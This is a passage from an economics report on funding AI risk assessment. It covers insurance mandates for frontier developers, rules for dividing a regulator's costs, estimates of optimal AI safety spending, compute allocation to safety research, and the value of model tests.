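Only part of a premium can pay for prevention. Insurers typically aim to pay out 40 to 60 percent of what they collect, so about $10 million to $14 million of a $24 million premium would go to expected claims. The rest must cover staff, sales and profit as well as any inspections or research. Even so, six developers each paying that premium would provide a useful sum.

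Large losses are harder to insure. A home insurer covers thousands of similar houses and has decades of records, so it can predict roughly how many will burn down. An AI insurer would have a handful of clients and almost no relevant history. In the example, one full claim of $300 million would use up more than two years of premiums from all six developers. A flaw shared by several developers could also lead to several claims at once. According to the article, insurers would probably stop offering cover much above $500 million, which is half the damage that counts as a catastrophe in New York.

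A cap on the payout also weakens the insurer's incentive to prevent accidents. A precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $100 million a year to society. It is worth only $2 million a year to an insurer whose payout is capped at $2 billion, so the insurer's appropriability is 2 percent. The article argues that a high enough cap would do little harm, because a company probably takes about as much care to avoid a $2 billion loss as a larger one. This is plausible for ordinary precautions, but less so for expensive research into rare disasters.

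According to the article, a law that simply required every AI company to buy modest insurance would probably achieve little. Insurers would exclude the worst dangers where they could, and the largest developers would insure themselves through "captives", subsidiaries that cover only their parent company. A developer with a captive pays the premium to itself, and no outsider has a reason to check its work.

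The article recommends a narrower mandate. A few frontier developers would have to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from a financially strong insurer that was not a captive. Since ordinary insurers would probably refuse, the government would encourage the developers to form their own mutual insurer. If the developers failed to agree, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

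A mutual insurer could fund research that no member would buy alone. Suppose a $10 million testing programme would cut each of six developers' insured losses by $3 million. A developer that paid for it alone would lose $7 million. An insurer that covered two of the six would save $6 million, which is still less than the programme's cost. A mutual with all six as members would save $18 million, so it would pay for the programme and return the gain through lower premiums.

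How much a mutual spent would depend on liability law, because an insurer pays only for harm that courts hold its client liable for. The RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue, so it adds little liability for insurers to price. If courts held developers liable only when they fell below normal industry practice, a mutual might prefer not to fund better tests, since these could raise the standard that all its members had to meet. Strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, would remove that motive.

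Insurers are also bad at finding dangers nobody has thought of. The article finds that they have priced known risks fairly well, even with poor data, but have failed badly with risks they had not considered. Cyber insurers handled two large attacks in 2017 without trouble but suffered heavy losses in 2020 and 2021, apparently because they had not foreseen how a pandemic would affect computer security. The article therefore suggests making horizon scanning a condition of the mandate. This would be one of the few ways to fund that work by law. However, the mutual might share the results only with its members unless the law also required it to publish them.

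Insurers would price this coverage crudely at first. An insurer could see how large a developer was and where customers used its models, but might not be able to tell which of two similar companies was more careful. It could still require particular precautions, as cyber insurers do. Critics also worry that private inspectors would crowd out public ones. If an insurer hired most of the few people able to test a frontier model, the government could lose the ability to check either the developer or the insurer.

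### Dividing a $30 million bill

New York's office could divide its costs among developers in several ways, and the choice affects more than how much each one pays. Suppose an office costs $30 million a year and six developers have to pay for it. The developers and their figures are invented.

| Developer | Revenue ($ billion) | Share of computing power | Equal shares ($ million) | By revenue ($ million) | By computing power ($ million) |
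|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30% | 5.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| B | 30 | 20% | 5.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 15 | 10% | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| D | 10 | 10% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| E | 4 | 25% | 5.0 | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| F | 1 | 5% | 5.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The two largest companies, A and B, pay least under equal shares. E and F prefer shares based on revenue, which suit E particularly well because it trains large models but does not yet sell much. C pays least when shares are based on computing power. D pays the same under either revenue or computing power and would object only to equal shares.

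Equal shares are the simplest to calculate, but they are hardest on newcomers. If a seventh company had just over $500 million in revenue, it would owe about $4.3 million, or 0.9 percent of its sales, while a company just below the threshold would owe nothing. If shares were based on revenue, the newcomer would owe about $150,000. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could lead small firms to give up on launching products, and an equal charge would add to that barrier. Established companies would have some reason to support equal shares as a way to keep out competitors.

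Sharing the cost by revenue requires deciding which revenue to count. New York's threshold includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates. If A also earned $300 billion from advertising and the office counted it, A's bill would rise from $12 million to $25.5 million, and the other five would pay only $4.5 million between them. Counting only revenue from AI would be fairer, but a company that adds AI to its existing products would have some freedom to decide how much of its revenue to attribute to AI.

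Computing power is probably a better guide than revenue to which companies are building the most dangerous models, but it is harder to check, because financial auditors already examine revenue. If the office counted all computing power, it would also charge developers for serving customers and running safety tests. If it exempted safety tests, developers would have a reason to label more of their work as safety testing. A charge this small would not slow anyone's training, unlike a serious tax on computing power.

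Customers would hardly notice any of the three rules. The $30 million is 0.03 percent of the six companies' revenue, or about half a cent on a $20 subscription. Companies might pass some of a revenue-based charge on to customers, because each extra sale slightly increases what they owe. An equal share does not change with sales, so it gives a company less reason to raise its prices.

The way costs are divided also affects how much influence each payer has. If A withdrew from the state, equal shares would rise by a fifth, from $5 million to $6 million. With shares based on revenue, the other developers' bills would rise by two-thirds, and B would owe $15 million instead of $9 million. They would then have a reason to support A if it demanded lighter treatment in return for staying. The office could reduce this pressure by capping any one company's share at, say, a quarter and keeping a reserve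 equal to a year's costs.

None of the three rules rewards a developer for being careful. They resemble the American fund for oil-spill damage, which collects a fixed tax on each barrel. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* criticises such funds because companies pay the same however safely they operate. This matters less for an office that only reads reports and inspects companies, since it does not pay for damage.

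For a bill of this size, AI revenue is probably the best basis for charging developers, with a modest minimum so that a company like E cannot train huge models while paying almost no fee. The office could also charge by the hour for unusually long investigations, as the nuclear regulator does for its reviews. But it should not charge for each incident report, because developers would then pay more for reporting honestly.

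## Estimates of how much should be spent, compared with what is spent

Even if a $30 million bill is divided fairly, $30 million may still be too little. A few economists have tried to calculate how much society should spend on making advanced AI less dangerous, and their estimates far exceed current spending. But the estimates cover safety as a whole, so they give little guidance on how much to spend on finding risks.

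### Current yearly spending

The table combines yearly figures from company accounts, government budgets and grant records. Anthropic's entry extends the earlier rough estimate of its safety compute to a full year. The lower figure doubles the amount for the first half of 2026. The higher figure applies the same percentages to the company's compute and infrastructure spending in the first nine months, which was $18.8 billion according to the investor research site Sacra. More than half of that spending came in the third quarter.

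| Payer or recipient | Yearly amount ($ million) | Kind of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, compute for safety | 780 to 1,100 | Safety in general |
| Other frontier developers, in-house work | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI Safety Fund | About 3 | Mainly anticipatory |
| AISI, Britain | About 80 | Safety in general, including much testing |
| CAISI (renamed CAISSI in 2026), United States | About 10 | Mainly anticipatory |
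| Classified American tests | Unknown | Anticipatory |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | About 7 | Safety in general |
| European AI Office | Unknown, apart from one tender of up to €9.08 million | The tender is anticipatory |
| All philanthropy for AI safety | 570 in 2025; 1,850 expected in 2026 | Safety in general |
| Part of philanthropy: METR and FAR.AI | About 18 | Mainly anticipatory |
| Part of philanthropy: forecasters, including Epoch AI | About 26 | Mainly anticipatory |
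| Part of philanthropy: horizon scanners | About 0.6 | Mainly anticipatory |
| Incident databases | Unknown | Anticipatory |

The entries marked "mainly anticipatory" add up to about $58 million a year. All the entries with a yearly figure add up to about $3 billion, using the 2026 forecast for philanthropy and counting each grant once. Actual spending on anticipatory work probably lies between these totals, but neither is a firm limit. The lower total leaves out all the tests that developers and AISI run themselves. The higher total includes a lot of mitigation and some grants that will take several years to spend, but it leaves out in-house work at every developer except Anthropic.

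That last gap could be larger than everything else in the table. Gan cites an estimate that about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development. If the same is true of the $50 billion OpenAI has committed for 2026, and 6 percent of that half goes to safety, OpenAI alone would add $1.5 billion. People outside the company can't tell whether it spends that much or a tenth of it.

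The largest data-centre companies, several of which also develop frontier models, were expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026. For every $1,000 of that investment, the world spends somewhere between 8 cents and $4.40 on the work in the table.

### Jones's estimate

The best-known attempt to calculate the right amount to spend is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), which considers the danger that AI kills everyone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, begins by comparing AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 percent of its GDP, mostly by reducing economic activity, in response to a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3 percent of people. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones admits there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount for Covid-19, and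 uses the comparison mainly to introduce a method.

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual American GDP per person (about $85,000). If people face this risk once in the next 10 to 20 years, they could reasonably pay 5 to 10 percent of their income each year to remove it. How much they should pay depends on how much risk the money removes.

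Jones combines these considerations in a formula. If s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Jones first tries a cautious effectiveness of 0.01, meaning that the risk falls by 0.01 percent when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones also assumes a risk of 1 percent and values a life at 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.018, so the best spending would be about 1.8 percent of GDP.

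In the full model, the effectiveness of spending changes as spending grows. The baseline assumptions are that the danger arrives after ten years, that spending can remove at most half of the 1 percent extinction risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year for those ten years, or 1.58 years' worth of GDP in total. This would remove two-thirds of the removable risk and leave a 0.67 percent chance of extinction.

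| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
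| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| The danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5 | 0.56% |

A higher value of life or a higher initial risk always raises recommended spending. More effective spending can raise or lower it, because society should spend less both when money barely reduces the risk and when a small amount reduces it greatly. Every row except the last leaves out future generations, so the large estimates do not depend on valuing people not yet born.

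Spending nothing can also be the right answer. Jones multiplies the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (0.5 in the baseline) by the number of years (10) and by what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). If the product were below 1, even the first dollar spent would bring less than a dollar of benefit. The baseline product is 3, but it would fall to 0.3 if the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if spending were ten times less effective.

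Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including initial risks from 0 to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When the initial risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 13 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that found a median risk estimate of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording, so the wider range is not extreme.

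One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, nearly 100 times the higher total for current spending. The gap is so large that errors in the table hardly matter, but it could change a great deal if the model is wrong. The model's weakest input is how much a billion dollars of safety work reduces the chance of extinction. Nobody has measured this, and Jones tries a wide range of values. Jones also doesn't model whether anyone could spend the money well. If 500 people assess frontier AI full-time from outside the companies, $290 billion would come to $580 million per person.

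But spending in Jones's sense includes forgone income as well as money for researchers. Most of the 4 percent that Americans "spent" on Covid-19 was income they never earned. A year's delay in releasing a dangerous model would also count, and could cost many billions of dollars without any increase in safety budgets.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises the different objection that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering its incentives to harm or help them. If it had good reasons to leave people alone, the initial risk would be lower, and so would the best level of spending. This would not affect the other danger Jones describes, people using AI to design a virus worse than smallpox.

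### A tax on computing chips

Jones ends by asking, "Should we tax GPUs and use the revenue to fund safety research?" GPUs are the chips that do most of the computing for AI. The case for intervening is that AI developers' actions have huge externalities, so the result without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. Jones does not propose a tax rate or work out the effects.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of the $700 billion of investment goes on chips, and that buyers would not cut their purchases in response to a tax. A 1 percent tax on chips would then raise $3.5 billion a year, more than the table's higher total. Raising $290 billion would take an 83 percent tax, and buyers would certainly cut their purchases long before the rate got that high.

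A chip tax would be easier to administer than rules about how developers divide their compute because, as Gan notes, outsiders can detect and count computing power much more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research. The government would need only to count chips to collect the tax, but it would still have to decide what qualified as safety research when it spent the money. The tax would also make safety tests more expensive to run. In the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm fewer resources makes AGI less safe when there are few firms, so a tax high enough to slow the industry might not reduce the danger unless spending the revenue did.

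### What people would pay to remove the risk

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches an even larger number than Jones's cautious one. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.) The paper models a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and chooses between risky AI and AI that is certain to bring abundance but costs a fraction of consumption every year forever. Even if the risk is only about 1 percent, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption to be safe. The paper concludes that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal".

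That conclusion doesn't yet follow, because 10 percent is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk, and complete safety is not available to buy. If the same money removed only a hundredth of the risk, the planner would pay far less. Jones's model is the better guide to a budget because people in it buy only as much risk reduction as the money can achieve.

Both estimates were calculated without surveying people about what they would pay. The $10 million value of a life draws on people's behaviour, such as the extra wages they accept for dangerous jobs, but those choices involve small risks. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a one in 100 chance.

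A survey could ask people directly what they would pay to reduce AI risk, but the answers would need checking, because people often offer similar sums for very different reductions in risk. A sound survey would ask one group about cutting the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent and another about cutting it to 0.1 percent. If both groups offered $50, the answers would show that people were worried but wouldn't help set a budget.

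### A third of research budgets

Some AI researchers have proposed a share of spending for safety without calculating it from the value of lives. Gan cites *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, which called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The article argued that safety research had fallen far behind capabilities research and needed comparable funding. Growiec and Prettner quote a 2024 estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety.

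Safety received 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in July 2026, less than a fifth of the proposed third. In the first half of that year, a third would have been about $2.2 billion of compute, instead of the $390 million that safety received. The comparison is loose because a research budget also pays staff and "ethical use" covers more than safety. A company could come much closer to what the proposal intends by moving a third of its researchers to safety than by moving a third of its chips.

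A fixed share grows with the industry, unlike OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its 2023 compute, but a developer can meet it by relabelling existing work. The figure of one third also reflects a judgement about priorities, so it is not evidence that a quarter would be too little or a half too much. None of it is reserved for evaluation or forecasting, so a developer could spend the whole third on training models to refuse requests.

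Similar ideas are still being considered. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents in its September 2026 report. The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of compute for safety research and customers.

### Who should give up the compute

If a minimum share of compute is reserved for safety research, that compute has to come from another use. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. The model reuses the scenario from Gan's work on racing labs, with 18 months at full speed and a 75 percent chance that people lose control of AI. The developer initially gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

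Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of this learning happens without dedicated compute, for example through studying models already in use. The other half requires dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns, so raising safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

A regulator then limits how much service customers can lose. In the main case, the limit is 11.5 percent of the value they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. That allows safety's share of compute to rise to 14.8 percent while the customers' share falls to 35.2 percent. Customers lose more than a fifth of their compute but only 11.5 percent of its value, because they give up the least valuable uses first.

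| How customers' compute goes to safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No extra safety work | 75% |
| Safety gets 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| Safety gets 25.8% early on, then 5% | 52% |
| Safety's share falls in up to twelve steps | 51% |

Starting early helps because most of the danger comes later, so knowledge gained in the first months protects against nearly all of it. Customers also lose less from an early cut, because the models they give up are weaker and the developer has fewer chips.

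Taking the compute from capability research instead of from customers reduces the danger by 25 percent more per unit moved, since slower progress leaves more time to learn. But it also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will release when it finishes. The better source depends on how useful those chips will be to customers. If all of them can serve customers immediately, delay causes a large loss of service, and taking compute from customers adds about a third more safety for the same loss. If none of them can, taking it from capability research adds about a third more. The two are equal when customers would end up with 63.5 percent of all compute after the research finishes.

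That threshold ranges from 36.5 percent to well over 100 percent, depending on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. If it is over 100 percent, capability research should always contribute. Otherwise, the result also depends on the share of compute already used for research. Anthropic's compute for everything except paying customers was above the model's 64 percent cut-off in early 2026, but the minimum figure for 2025 was just below it, at 62 percent, so the model's result for the company could have changed within a year.

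Gan notes that the fall in the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent is specific to a scenario built on the AI Futures Project's example. Gan assumed that safety research is productive, setting its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. If the danger continues after the AI surpasses human experts, a steady 14.5 percent share for safety still leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99 percent.

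The model includes no prices, so it cannot convert a share of compute into a budget. It is more useful for showing that the timing of safety work can matter as much as who gives up the compute.

### What a test is worth

In all three models, the decision-maker knows how dangerous AI is and how spending will change the danger, and spending lowers the risk directly. But a test that finds a dangerous ability doesn't make a model safer until someone repairs the model, restricts it or prepares for the danger. The value of anticipatory work therefore depends on what people would do with the results.

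One exercise in Gan comes close to such an estimate. A regulator must commit to fixed shares of compute before learning how safety research works, and Gan compares the result under 13 possibilities with what a fully informed regulator would achieve. Knowing whether safety work also made models more capable would have reduced the regulator's worst error from 5.9 percentage points to zero, because that fact changed which choices were feasible, while knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not have reduced it. Gan cautions that the exercise assumes free and perfect information, so it doesn't show what such research is worth in general.

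The same principle applies to a single test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is about to release a model that may have a dangerous ability. If it does, releasing it will cause $2 billion of harm. The developer can prevent all of the harm by fixing the model before release, which costs $150 million in delay and work whether or not the model is dangerous.

If the model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, releasing it without repairing it has an expected cost of $100 million. Repair costs $150 million, so without a test, society does better if the developer releases the model as it is. A perfect test would let the developer repair the model only when necessary, at an expected cost of 5 percent of $150 million, or $7.5 million. The test is therefore worth up to $92.5 million.

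A more realistic test might catch 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of safe ones. It would flag 13.5 percent of all models, and repairing those would cost $20 million on average. The dangerous models it missed would cost another $20 million. The expected total would be about $40 million, so even this test would save $60 million.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test ($ million) | Value of the imperfect test ($ million) |
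|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | 1.9 | 0 |
| 5% | Release | 92.5 | 60 |
| 50% | Repair | 75 | 0 |

The imperfect test is worthless in the first and last rows because it cannot change the decision. When the model is very unlikely to be dangerous, most alarms are false, and releasing it is still the better choice after an alarm. When the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, a good result still leaves an 18 percent chance that it is dangerous, so the developer should repair it anyway. A test is worth buying only if at least one possible result would change the decision and the expected gain from that change exceeds the test's price.

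So far the example has counted the harm to everyone. If the developer bears only 8 percent of it, as in the earlier worked example, a dangerous release costs the developer $160 million, slightly more than the repair. At a 5 percent chance of danger, a perfect test would save the developer $500,000 on average and society $92.5 million. If the developer bears 7 percent of the harm, it would rather release a model it knows is dangerous than repair it, so no test is worth anything to it.

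A grant for testing would not solve that problem, because the developer might accept a free test and ignore the result. Gujarat's factories similarly changed little when accurate reports were unlikely to lead to serious penalties. Liability, or a regulator able to stop the release, would make the test more valuable by giving someone a reason to act on the result.

Publishing the result can also help people other than the developer make decisions. If 1,000 hospitals would each save $20,000 by repairing their networks after reading it, the test is worth another $20 million even if the developer does nothing. The value of a published test is the sum of its value to everyone who might use it, which is Samuelson's condition for a public good applied to information.

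The same method could estimate how much a forecast is worth. The best level of spending is zero in a third of Jones's simulations, but the average across all of them is 8.1 percent of GDP. A government might redirect hundreds of billions of dollars if it believed research that identified which simulations were closest to reality. The value of horizon scanning is much harder to estimate, because the calculation starts with a list of possible dangers and decisions, and a scan is meant to find the ones missing from that list.
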